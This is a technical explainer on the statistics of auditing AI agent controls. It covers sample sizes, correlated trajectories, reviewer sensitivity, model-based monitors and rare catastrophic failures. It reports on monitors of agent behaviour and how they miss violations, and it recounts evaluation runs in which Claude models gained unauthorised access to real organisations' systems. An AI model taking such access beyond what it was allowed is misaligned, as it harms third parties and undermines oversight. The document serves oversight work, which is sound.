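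The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariances of all ordered pairs. A customer with m trajectories contributes m variances of v and m(m − 1) covariances of ρv, so the variance of that customer's total is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Suppose trajectories come in groups of m, the outcome of each has variance v, and any two in the same group have correlation ρ. The variance of a group's failure count is then mv(1 + (m − 1)ρ), compared with mv if the trajectories were independent. The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is called the design effect, and dividing the number of trajectories by it gives the effective sample size. For groups of 20 with ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. A sample of 2,995 trajectories with no failures then has an effective size of about 624, and the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 0.48 percent.

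| Correlation within a customer | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,995 | 0.10 percent |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,536 | 0.19 percent |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 624 | 0.48 percent |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 285 | 1.0 percent |
| 1 | 20 | 150 | 2.0 percent |

Reading more trajectories from the same customers soon stops helping, because each customer's trajectories are worth at most 1/ρ independent ones, or five in this example. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the same limit when language models rated the same answer ten times. The correlation between ratings was 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

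The design effect describes variance, so it only approximates the bound for a sample with no deviations, and the bound it gives is slightly too high. In about the worst case with a correlation of 0.2, the filter fails a fifth of the time for 2 percent of customers and never for the rest. The overall deviation rate is then 0.4 percent, but a sample of 150 customers has a 5 percent chance of including none of the affected ones. The exact bound is therefore about 0.4 percent, compared with 0.48 percent from the design effect.

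The best remedy is to spread the sample over more customers. If the reviewers keep reading 20 trajectories per customer, they need about 14,400 to bring the bound back to 0.1 percent. If they instead draw 2,995 at random from the whole million, nearly all will come from different customers, and the design effect will be only about 1.01.

IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), a standard from the international convention on plant pests, includes a separate method for pests that cluster within a shipment. A comment that the IPPC published on the draft called this method impractical and argued that it was unnecessary, because the hypergeometric formula holds for any distribution of pests if inspectors draw units at random. That is correct for a finished shipment, and for all the trajectories from a finished quarter. Even if all the deviations belonged to one customer, the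 bound from a simple random sample of trajectories would be the same. Clustering matters if reviewers select whole customers, or if the company wants to make a claim about future customers.

How much repeated runs reduce uncertainty depends on whether a claim covers new problems or only the ones tested. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. For about 80 percent of the pairings of model and problem, the five runs either all passed or all failed. Treating each model's 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for describing performance on these 99. In the second case, differences in difficulty between problems add no sampling error, because the test already contains every problem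 of interest.

### Estimating the correlation

To estimate ρ, reviewers need at least two trajectories from each customer and some deviations. Suppose they draw two trajectories from each of 1,000 customers and find 20 deviations, one each from 16 customers and two each from 2 customers. For 4 of the 20 deviations, the same customer's other trajectory also deviated, so ρ is roughly 4/20, or 0.2.

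The full calculation compares the variation within customers to the variation between them. For each customer, let q be the share of the R sampled trajectories that deviate. The variance within customers, W, is the average of q(1 − q) × R/(R − 1). The variance between customers, B, is the variance of the q values minus W/R, which removes the part due to chance. The correlation is then ρ = B/(B + W). Here W is 0.0080 and B is 0.0019, so ρ is 0.19.

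Researchers disagree about how many runs it takes to estimate the correlation, partly because they want different precision. Zhou, Wen and colleagues find two or three runs per problem sufficient, with an average error of about 0.1. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend a standard error of at most 0.03 and say that estimates settle after 8 to 16 runs for structured tasks and 32 or more for complex reasoning. An error of 0.1 is large for the filter, because with 20 trajectories per customer, the sample is worth 1,033 independent trajectories at a correlation of 0.1 and 447 at 0.3.

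For a fixed number of runs, adding cases is usually better than adding repetitions. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68 percent lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

The company can't assume that a published correlation applies to its own control. Zhou, Wen and colleagues found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95 for programming problems. Mustahsan and colleagues found correlations from 0.30 to 0.77 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps. Both studies repeated identical tasks, and runs of the same task probably have more in common than different requests from one customer. Both also measured whether the model succeeded, and a control's deviations may cluster quite differently.

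A clean sample gives no estimate of ρ. With no deviations, W and B are both zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Resampling the data doesn't help either. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, correctly calculates its intervals by resampling whole tasks rather than individual calls, but warns that the intervals can break down when the outcomes are constant. Any resample of 150 clean customers is also clean, so the interval runs from zero to zero whatever the true correlation is.

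The company therefore needs evidence from elsewhere. It could use deviations from earlier quarters, or stage a test in which agents try to send out invented personal data and see whether the filter's misses cluster by customer. Without such evidence, it can assume a correlation of 1, which means counting customers instead of trajectories. The 150 clean customers then support a bound of only 2 percent.

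### Outages within the quarter

Trajectories can be linked by when they ran, just as they can be linked by customer. Suppose the refund gate was off for one day in the 90-day quarter and worked perfectly on the other 89. The large UK audit firms usually test at most 60 items. A random sample of 60 trajectories with large refunds has a 51 percent chance of containing none from the day the gate was off, since (89/90)^60 is 0.51.

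The clean-sample formula is still correct. A one-day outage in a 90-day quarter is a deviation rate of 1.1 percent, and 60 clean items rule out only rates above about 5 percent. If a control either works or is off, and traffic is steady, a 5 percent bound allows an outage of four and a half days, a 1 percent bound nearly 22 hours, and a 0.1 percent bound about 2 hours and 10 minutes. A company that claims its gate worked throughout the quarter should say how long an outage its sample could have missed.

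Sampling by day finds long outages more reliably than sampling from the whole quarter. The table compares 90 refunds chosen at random from the quarter with one chosen at random from each day.

| Failure during the quarter | Chance of finding it: 90 at random | Chance of finding it: one from each day |
|---|---|---|
| Gate off for one full day | 64 percent | 100 percent |
| Gate off for six hours in one day | 22 percent | 25 percent |
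| 1 percent of refunds, scattered over the quarter | 60 percent | 60 percent |

Sampling by day hardly helps detect the six-hour outage, because the one refund sampled from that day probably falls outside the outage. The company could put all 5,000 refunds in time order and review every 13th from a random starting point. If refunds arrive evenly, six hours contain about 14 of them, so this sample of about 385 would include at least one from any six-hour outage. A simple random sample needs nearly 1,000 refunds for a 95 percent chance of including one. However, regular spacing may repeatedly miss a brief fault that follows a schedule, such as a nightly restart, because the fault may always fall between the sampled refunds.

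The company could also test a coded gate by submitting a fake unapproved refund every hour and checking that the gate blocks it. One blocked attempt is good evidence that the gate will work for the rest of that hour, as long as the code and its settings stay the same. It would be much weaker evidence for a language-model filter, which could block the fake refund and miss the next real unapproved one.

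### Changes of model version

Suppose the company replaces the model behind its filter four times in a 90-day quarter, so that five versions each handle 200,000 trajectories over 18 days. If one version has a deviation rate of 0.4 percent and the others never fail, the average for the quarter is 0.08 percent. The company could truthfully claim an average below 0.1 percent, even though customers faced a rate of 0.4 percent for 18 days.

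A random sample of 2,995 trajectories would contain about 600 from each of the five versions. If all are clean, the bound is 0.1 percent for the quarter but 0.5 percent for each version on its own. Certifying every version at 0.1 percent takes 2,995 clean trajectories from each, or about 15,000 in total. The Bonferroni correction for making five claims at once raises the total to about 23,000.

A version that ran only briefly needs nearly as many reviews as one that ran longer. If it handled one day's traffic, about 11,000 trajectories, reviewers would still have to read about 2,600 of them.

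The IPPC tells inspectors to sample each lot separately and to form lots from units with the same origin, grower and treatment. It warns that inspectors who combine different commodities for convenience may be unable to draw statistical conclusions. This is stricter than statistically necessary, since a random sample from a mixture still supports a claim about the mixture's average. But a customer who used the agent under one version will care more about that version than about the average across versions.

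Some updates do not require a new sample. If the agent's model changes but the refund gate's code does not, the gate's records from before and after the update can form one population. A language-model filter may need a new sample even if it is unchanged, because a new agent may write messages that it handles badly, much as a control designed for positive amounts fails on negative ones. When the filter's own model changes, old results are even less relevant. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose separate safety layers for agents and say developers must re-estimate the layers' success rates from new records after any model update.

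Frequent updates can make a strict claim impossible to support. With a new version every 18 days, each version handles only about 1,000 large refunds. Even if reviewers read all of them and find no deviations, the upper bound on that version's deviation rate for further refunds is 0.3 percent. Zhou, Rong and colleagues prove a similar limit for saved answers, since rarely requested ones may go out of date before the system has enough evidence to trust them.

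### Change logs and unannounced changes

The company can sample by version only if it knows when the versions changed. A change log provides the dates and can also reveal an hour-long shutdown that a sample would probably miss. The log should cover the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and settings as well as the models. It cannot show how a change affected the deviation rate, so the company still needs a sample from each period.

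The log may also omit changes a provider makes without notice. When a service provider's audit report ends well before the date that matters, the PCAOB tells auditors to ask the client's managers about any processing errors since then and any changes to contracts, contact staff or the data the provider sends. A company could ask its model provider similar questions and look for sudden shifts in the agent's output.

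Zhou, Rong and colleagues tested how much it matters whether changes in the facts are announced. When a change is announced, their system discards its saved answer and starts collecting evidence again. It also runs a statistical detector for unannounced changes. When every change was announced, the system gave no outdated answers. When no changes were announced, it gave 66 outdated answers per 10,000 questions with the detector and 810 without it. They also proved that, in most cases, no method can guarantee safety after every change without some information about when changes happen.

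The detector keeps a running score that rises after a failure, falls after a success and never goes below zero. It raises an alarm when the score reaches a set level. Without the floor at zero, a long run of successes could push the score so low that later failures would take longer to trigger the alarm. To detect a rise in the failure rate from 5 to 25 percent, one failure should count about seven times as much as one success. If they count equally, the score tends to fall even after the rise, because three-quarters of the results are still successes.

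By the same formula, one deviation must offset about 2,560 clean trajectories if the detector is to catch a rise in the filter's deviation rate from 0.01 to 0.1 percent. Even after such a rise, reviewers would see only about one deviation in every 1,000 trajectories they read, so the detector would react slowly. It would therefore be hard to replace a complete change log with this detector when deviations are rare. Zhou, Rong and colleagues also had an exact check for every answer they audited, whereas a reviewer looking for leaks of personal data often has to use judgement.

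### Bounds that allow for dependence

Several published methods for agents assume independence. AgentAssay defines its sample size as a number of independent runs. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a bound that stays valid whenever the user stops sampling, but the samples must be independent answers to one fixed input. The bound therefore isn't guaranteed to hold for a mix of related customer requests.

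Bensalem and colleagues call deriving bounds from dependent agent records an open problem. They give two reasons. The stronger one is that each step depends on the steps before it. The other is that the same instructions can lead to different plans, but runs can vary in this way and still be independent. They list several partial remedies, including martingale bounds, and note that nobody has extended these to records of varying length from several safety layers.

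A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. The confidence sequence for the filter uses one, and a similar one gives a bound for dependent trajectories. Suppose reviewers read trajectories in date order, and let pᵢ be the chance that trajectory i deviates, given all the earlier results. The new martingale starts at 1, is multiplied by 1/(1 − pᵢ) after each clean trajectory, and drops to zero after a deviation. Like the filter's, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. After 2,995 clean trajectories, the company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the values of pᵢ average less than 0.1 percent.

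This looks like the original bound and holds under any kind of dependence, but it covers only the trajectories that the reviewers read. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each quarter that a provider's update disables the filter for the whole quarter, and the filter otherwise never fails. One clean trajectory then proves that the filter works this quarter, and the next 2,994 add no further evidence. The average of the pᵢ is indeed tiny, but there is still a 10 percent chance that the filter won't work next quarter.

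Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, derive a bound that extends to later, dependent attempts under a strong assumption. In their setting, testers check whether an agent can complete a dangerous task with several stages by starting it at each stage separately and recording whether it gets through. In one example, the agent fails ten times at each of four stages. With 97.5 percent confidence, its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 percent over 169 attempts at individual stages, provided each failure sends it back to the beginning. If it keeps its progress after a failure, this bound holds for only 10 attempts.

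The later attempts can depend on one another, and the agent may remember earlier ones, but its chance of passing a stage must never exceed its chance in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this. Limiting only the average chance is not enough, as Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show with a hidden common cause. Suppose that in 10 percent of deployments the agent has some advantage that gets it through every stage, and in the rest it always fails. Its average chance at each stage is then 10 percent. If attempts were independent, it would get through both stages of a two-stage task on the first try 1 percent of the time, but this agent does so 10 percent of the time.

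## Reviewers that miss deviations

All the sample sizes so far assume that a reviewer who reads a trajectory containing a deviation will recognise it. The PCAOB distinguishes sampling risk, which arises because a sample can differ from the population, from nonsampling risk, which covers everything else that can go wrong. According to its sampling standard, an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a problem, because the procedure may be unsuitable or the auditor may fail to notice an error in the right document.

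The standard adds that good planning and supervision can make this risk negligible. The PCAOB's *A Firm's System of Quality Control* (2024) amends the paragraph from 15 December 2026 but keeps that claim. The only change is to the last sentence, which loses a reference to an older quality-control standard that the document withdraws. But the same document reports that in about 40 percent of the listed-company audits that inspectors reviewed in 2022, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. These cases suggest that planning and supervision often fall short, though not all of them involved overlooked errors.

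A larger sample doesn't reduce nonsampling risk. Suppose reviewers recognise an unapproved refund nine times out of ten, and exactly one of the quarter's 5,000 large refunds was unapproved. Even if they read all 5,000, they have a 10 percent chance of missing it, so the company could not rule out a single unapproved refund with 95 percent confidence.

### How sensitivity changes the sample size

Reviewer sensitivity, s, is the share of true deviations that a reviewer recognises. If the deviation rate is p, a randomly chosen trajectory contains a deviation that the reviewer recognises with probability ps. The chance that n independent trajectories all appear clean is therefore (1 − ps)^n. Setting this to 5 percent makes ps about 3/n, so the upper bound on the deviation rate is

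p ≈ 3/(ns)

If a reviewer recognises half the deviations, the bound doubles, or the sample must be twice as large to support the same claim. The table applies this to the filter that checks the agent's closing messages for other customers' personal data.

| Reviewer sensitivity | Bound after 2,995 apparently clean trajectories | Trajectories needed for a bound of 0.1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.10 percent | 2,995 |
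| 90 percent | 0.11 percent | 3,328 |
| 50 percent | 0.20 percent | 5,990 |
| 20 percent | 0.50 percent | 14,978 |

Careful reviewers can have a sensitivity near one half. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Two people independently read the same 80 conversations. The first flagged 15 as defective, the second flagged 9, and they agreed on 8. The second reader found 8 of the first reader's 15, or 53 percent, and the first found 8 of the second's 9, or 89 percent. These percentages estimate the readers' sensitivities if their flags are correct and they miss defects independently. If both tend to overlook the same subtle defects, their true sensitivities are lower.

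A second reviewer lowers the bound more by reading new trajectories than by rereading the first reviewer's. If two reviewers each recognise half the deviations, independently of each other, together they recognise 75 percent. The bound is 0.13 percent if both read the same 2,995 trajectories and 0.1 percent if each reads a different 2,995. Some overlap is still worthwhile because it helps the company estimate the reviewers' sensitivity.

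### False alarms

Reviewers also flag trajectories that are fine. Specificity, c, is the share of clean trajectories that a reviewer correctly clears. The share of all trajectories that the reviewer flags, q, combines correct flags and false alarms:

q = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model reviewers and estimate s and c from human-labelled cases.

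*PROBE* (2026), a paper on checking whether agents follow policies, provides an example in which most flags are false. Two of its authors labelled the same cases as a model reviewer, with these results:

| | People found a violation | People found none |
|---|---|---|
| Model flagged it | 38 | 121 |
| Model cleared it | 4 | 44 |

The model flagged 159 of the 207 cases, or 76.8 percent, and 76 percent of its flags were false. Its sensitivity was 38/42, or 90.5 percent, and its specificity was 44/165, or 26.7 percent. The correction gives

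(0.768 + 0.267 − 1)/(0.905 + 0.267 − 1) = 20 percent

which matches the 42 violations that people found. It has to match, because s and c come from the same 207 cases. In practice, the company would estimate them from one set of cases and apply them to another, and small errors would then matter a great deal. With a specificity of 30 percent, the same calculation gives a violation rate of 33 percent. With 23 percent, it gives a rate below zero.

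The trouble comes from the denominator, s + c − 1, which is only 0.17 here. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. The correction can also fail when there are too few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

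When deviations are rare, even an accurate reviewer isn't good enough for this method. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 99 percent reads the quarter's one million trajectories, of which 1,000 contain a leak. It flags 900 of the leaks and 9,990 clean trajectories, so 92 percent of its flags are false. The correction recovers the true rate of 0.1 percent if the company knows the specificity exactly. If the company assumes a specificity of 99 percent but it is actually 99.1 percent, the corrected rate is negative. If it is actually 98.9 percent, a filter that never failed would appear to fail 0.11 percent of the time. Estimating specificity with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would take about a million labelled clean trajectories.

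It is better to have people check the flagged trajectories. False alarms then take time to check but don't distort the count, as long as the people judge the flags correctly.

### Letting a model read every trajectory

If a model can read a million trajectories, the company might not need to sample. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) reports that auditors already sometimes apply software to every transaction in an account, and have used it to test the details of every item.

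An argument for full reading is that it removes sampling error. If the filter fails 100 times in the quarter, a sample of 2,995 trajectories has a 74 percent chance of containing none of the failures, but a model with a sensitivity of 90 percent would find about 90 of them. The company could then contact the affected customers, which a sample doesn't allow. A model can also read each trajectory from start to finish. This matters because Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that many violations occur midway through runs that may still end with a correct and harmless answer.

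Some model reviewers also do very well in tests. *ScopeBench* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents stay within agreed limits, compared a model's verdicts with those of five people. The model recognised all 57 violations that all five people agreed on. In a second test, on long trajectories, it recognised all 36 violations that an expert found.

If the filter's rate is 0.1 percent, the quarter's million trajectories contain 1,000 leaks. The chance that a reviewer misses all of them is (1 − s)^1000, which is below 5 percent even if s is only 0.3 percent. On this reasoning, even a very poor reviewer seems to be enough to rule out a rate of 0.1 percent if it flags nothing.

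But the calculation assumes that the model misses each leak independently. If all 1,000 leaks take a form that the model doesn't recognise, such as customer names inside a file link, it will miss every one. Its sensitivity might be 90 percent on its test set and zero on this quarter's leaks. Reading more trajectories doesn't help, because the model makes the same mistake each time. Having the model read every trajectory therefore removes a sampling error that the company can calculate, but leaves it relying on a sensitivity that it doesn't know.

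The ordering agent's developers ran a model reviewer and an automatic pass-or-fail gate on every test conversation. In a batch of 100, the gate reported no failures, but a person who read them all confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Rogan–Gladen correction is useless here. When the reported failure rate q is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity.

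The model had often detected the problems. It wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 described faults in order confirmation or the shopping cart, but the scoring form had no suitable category, so the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The gate also did not use the scores, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. A company that measures sensitivity should therefore test the whole process, from the model's reading to the report that reaches a person.

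### How accurate model reviewers are

*Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tests a cheaper way to check stored trajectories. One model reads each trajectory once and writes a short factual account, called a ledger. Another model then checks the ledger against each rule. The customer service test used 300 trajectories from simulated airline and retail agents, with rules such as a ban on cancelling a reservation.

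Accuracy here is the chance that the reviewer gives a random violation a higher suspicion score than a random compliant trajectory, so guessing scores 0.5. The main reviewer was a small model with 12 billion parameters.

| What the reviewer used | Rules that name the tool | Same rules in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Full trajectory | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Ledger | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| List of tool calls extracted by a script | 0.96 | 0.93 |

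The first two rows may understate what the model can do, because the text it received omitted the tool calls in half the trajectories. The script did best on these rules but scored 0.50, no better than guessing, on rules that combine several facts, such as a limit on the total refunded. A script could therefore help check whether a single refund had approval, but it might miss a $900 refund that the agent split in two.

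Ledgers work better for rules about actions than for rules about the content of messages. On two rules that required judgement, including a ban on sharing private information, the model did worse with ledgers than with full trajectories. The company should therefore give full trajectories to a model reviewer that checks for leaks of personal data.

These scores show how well a reviewer ranks trajectories, not what share of violations it catches. Nagarajan and colleagues report that share for a different test, in which agents carry out office tasks and sometimes a hidden harmful one. On rules that combined several facts, with false alarms limited to 10 percent, the small model caught 60 percent of violations when it read ledgers and 6 percent when it read full trajectories. A model with 31 billion parameters caught 45 percent when it read full trajectories. Larger models would probably do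 better, but the company would have to measure by how much. The study didn't test agents that try to hide evidence from the reviewer.

The ordering agent's gate had a much lower sensitivity, catching 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and 0 of 23 defects in another. The developers had generated the conversations and included many difficult ones, so the gate might do better on ordinary traffic. The variation between these results is a reason not to reuse a published figure. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so a rate measured on one agent does not necessarily apply to another.

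### Combining a model with human reviewers

The company can have a model read all 1,000,000 trajectories, then have people check the ones it flags and read a random sample of the ones it clears. This provides most of the benefit of full reading without trusting the model's sensitivity. *Transport-Safe Evaluation* also recommends auditing a random sample with known selection probabilities.

Suppose 500 trajectories contain a leak, a rate of 0.05 percent, or half the tolerable rate. The model again has 90 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity.

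1. The model flags 450 of the leaks and 9,995 clean trajectories, 10,445 in total.
2. People check the flagged trajectories and confirm the 450 leaks.
3. The tolerable rate of 0.1 percent allows 1,000 leaks, so the company can certify the filter if it can show that the model missed at most 550.
4. The model cleared 989,555 trajectories, and 550 of these is 0.056 percent. By the clean-sample formula, people must read about 5,400 of them and find no leaks.

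Only 50 leaks remain among the cleared trajectories, so a sample of 5,400 has a 76 percent chance of containing none. If the company samples 8,500 and allows one leak, the filter passes 93 percent of the time. With sampling alone, the company needs about 31,400 trajectories for this filter to pass 95 percent of the time.

The last sample gives an upper bound on the number of leaks the model missed, and therefore on the total for the quarter. It also gives a lower bound on the model's sensitivity. If the model caught 450 leaks and missed at most 550, its sensitivity is at least 45 percent. This bound is far below the true figure of 90 percent, but the company can defend it without assuming anything about how the model works.

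The sample can't reveal leaks that people don't recognise. If they recognise only half, the bound on missed leaks doubles to 1,100. The sample also can't reveal events that the system never logged. This is a real problem, as *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which existing agent logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps.

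This calculation needs a random sample, so reviewers can't just pick the cleared trajectories with the highest suspicion scores. They also shouldn't see the model's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that displaying the verdict on its labelling form pulls people's answers towards it. The company can avoid this bias by mixing flagged and cleared trajectories in one queue.

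### Testing reviewers with known deviations

The company measures sensitivity directly by giving reviewers trajectories that it knows contain deviations and counting how many they recognise. The clean-sample formula applies, with missed deviations in place of control failures, so a reviewer who recognises all of 59 known deviations supports a sensitivity of at least 95 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If the reviewer misses one, the company needs 93 known deviations to support the same claim. Supporting a sensitivity of at least 99 percent at the same confidence takes 299 with no misses.

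By this standard, the result of 57 out of 57 in *ScopeBench* supports a sensitivity of at least 94.9 percent, and the result of 36 out of 36 supports at least 92 percent. The known deviations must also be independent, because 59 versions of one leak with different names are closer to one test than to 59.

Both the sensitivity test and the main sample could give a wrong result by chance, so the company has to account for both. To claim a deviation rate below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence overall, it can apply the Bonferroni correction and set each bound at 97.5 percent confidence. The reviewer then has to recognise all 72 known deviations in the test, and the company needs 3,882 apparently clean trajectories instead of 2,995.

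A common way to obtain known deviations is to plant them in clean trajectories. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated support desk and found that the share of planted faults a reviewer flags can overstate how many it detects. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged, yet a model shown only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of these faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected any of them, because the request and reply were the same as in the clean version, and it flagged many clean runs too.

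Mohammadi therefore recommends taking the share of faulty versions that the reviewer flags and subtracting the share of clean originals that it flags. For these four faults, the difference was zero. It rose to 0.69 when the reviewer saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, and to 1.00 when it was told to check each step. The reviewer in *PROBE* has a similar weakness. Its sensitivity was 90 percent, but it also flagged 73 percent of the cases in which people found no violation.

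Planted deviations may be easier to recognise than real ones. The people who plant them can include only faults they have thought of, and they probably wrote the reviewers' instructions with those faults in mind. A planted fault often changes one step in an otherwise tidy run, whereas a real one may depend on several steps. The ordering agent's reviewer caught some faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, but mostly missed those that required comparing messages, such as an order confirmed after the customer had changed the cart. Real deviations can also be too easy to recognise if the company keeps only the clear ones. Of the 74 violations that most of the five people in *ScopeBench* identified, 17 were not identified by all five, and the perfect score excludes these.

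The best test cases are real deviations that the company found without reading trajectories. If its payment ledger contains 100 large refunds with no matching approval, the company can investigate them and give reviewers the trajectories of the confirmed deviations without saying what is wrong. No such ledger exists for leaks of personal data. Customer complaints can reveal some leaks, but customers complain mostly about those that are easy to notice.

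Human reviewers need the same test. The company should slip known deviations into their normal work, because people who know they are taking a test may read more carefully than they do after 2,000 clean trajectories.

### What the review costs

On the simulated customer-service trajectories, the small model used about 4,200 tokens (short pieces of text) to check one full trajectory against one rule, so checking a million would take about 4.2 billion tokens. The table shows the cost of the combined design with 8,500 cleared trajectories, assuming $1 per million tokens and five minutes of human reading per trajectory at $50 per hour.

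| Step | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads every trajectory | 4.2 billion tokens | $4,200 |
| People check flagged trajectories | 10,445 trajectories, 870 hours | $43,500 |
| People read cleared trajectories | 8,500 trajectories, 708 hours | $35,400 |

The total is about $83,000, compared with about $131,000 for people to read 31,400 trajectories under the plan without a model. Human time is about 95 percent of the cost, and more than half of that time is spent checking flags, nearly all of them false. Cutting false alarms from 1 percent to 0.1 percent of clean trajectories would save about 750 hours, provided the model still caught as many leaks. With false alarms at 10 percent, the limit in the office test, people would need more than 8,000 hours to check about 100,000 flags, and sampling without a model would be far cheaper.

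Longer trajectories raise the model's share of the cost. In the office test, one check of a full trajectory took about 30,000 tokens, so the model would cost $30,000 for a million trajectories. Ledgers save money when reviewers check several rules. For seven customer-service rules, they took about 13,500 tokens per trajectory, including those used to write the ledger, compared with 29,700 for rereading the trajectory for each rule. For a single rule, ledgers cost more than reading the trajectory directly.

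## Why rare catastrophic failures escape sampling

A certified deviation rate of 0.1 percent permits 1,000 leaks in the quarter's 1,000,000 trajectories. The company might accept that if each leak reveals one customer's first name, but not if a single leak could expose the whole customer database. The company therefore has to set the tolerable rate according to how much harm a deviation can do.

### Deriving the tolerable rate from the harm

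Let N be the number of trajectories in a quarter, L the loss from one deviation, and B the average loss per quarter that the company will accept from deviations of that kind. With a deviation rate of p, the average loss is N × p × L, so the tolerable rate is

p = B / (N × L)

Suppose the company accepts an average loss of $100,000 a quarter from each kind of leak. The figures for the losses are invented.

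| What leaks | Loss from one leak | Leaks allowed per quarter | Tolerable rate | Clean trajectories needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One customer's first name | $100 | 1,000 | 0.1 percent | 2,995 |
| One customer's payment details | $10,000 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| The whole customer database | $100 million | 0.001 | 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

The agent would take 750 years to produce 3 billion trajectories. The required sample is about 3/p, where p is the highest acceptable leak rate. This equals 3 × N × L / B, where N is the number of trajectories per quarter, L is the cost of one leak, and B is the acceptable loss per quarter. The required sample therefore exceeds the quarter's entire traffic when one leak costs more than a third of B, or about $33,000 here. Above that figure, even a quarter with no leaks is too little data to show that the filter is good enough.

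An average may be the wrong measure for a loss that would bankrupt the company. The company could instead limit the chance of any database leak in the next quarter, for example to 5 percent. Solving 1 − (1 − p)^N = 0.05 gives a leak rate of about 1 in 19.5 million trajectories. Ruling out that rate with 95 percent confidence takes about 58 million clean trajectories, or more than 14 years of traffic if conditions stay the same. A busier agent would not shorten the wait, because it collects evidence faster but also takes the risk more often. With the uniform starting belief, only 19 clean quarters were needed for a similar prediction, because that method averages over all possible rates, while this one has to rule out every rate above the limit.

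### Finding a single deviation

The company may only want to find out whether a catastrophic leak happened last quarter. Suppose exactly one of the N trajectories contains a leak. A random sample of n trajectories includes it with probability n/N, so for a 95 percent chance of finding it, n must be 95 percent of N, or 950,000 trajectories. At five minutes each, reading them would take about 79,000 hours, a year's work for 40 people. A sample of 2,995 trajectories, which is enough to support a claim of a failure rate below 0.1 percent, would have only a 0.3 percent chance of including the leak.

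If D of the quarter's N trajectories contain deviations, a random sample of n trajectories misses all of them with probability of about (1 − n/N)^D. To keep that probability at or below 5%, the share of trajectories reviewed, n/N, must be at least about 1 − 0.05^(1/D).

| Deviations among 1,000,000 trajectories | Reviews for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 950,000 |
| 2 | 776,000 |
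| 10 | 259,000 |
| 100 | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 2,990 |

A company can learn that its filter has a fault by finding one of ten first-name leaks, but it needs to find all ten database leaks because it has to respond to each one.

### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 evaluation runs, or test sessions, in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation. A misconfiguration had left internet access open in test environments that should have been closed.

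Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. A random sample would probably have missed them all unless it was very large.

| Runs sampled at random | Chance of including at least one of the six |
|---|---|
| 59 | 0.25 percent |
| 3,000 | 12 percent |
| 55,400 | 95 percent |

Even the largest of these samples would probably have missed at least one of the three incidents. Two of the incidents consisted of a single run each, so a 95 percent chance of finding all three requires sampling about 137,400 runs, or 97.5 percent of the total.

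The count of six also includes only the runs that the review found. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access, and that these contained a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. Reading all 141,006 runs would not have revealed the seventh, just as a sample from the approval log cannot reveal refunds that bypassed the gate. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. If each run is one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 from this larger collection would have had about a 0.004 percent chance of including any of the seven.

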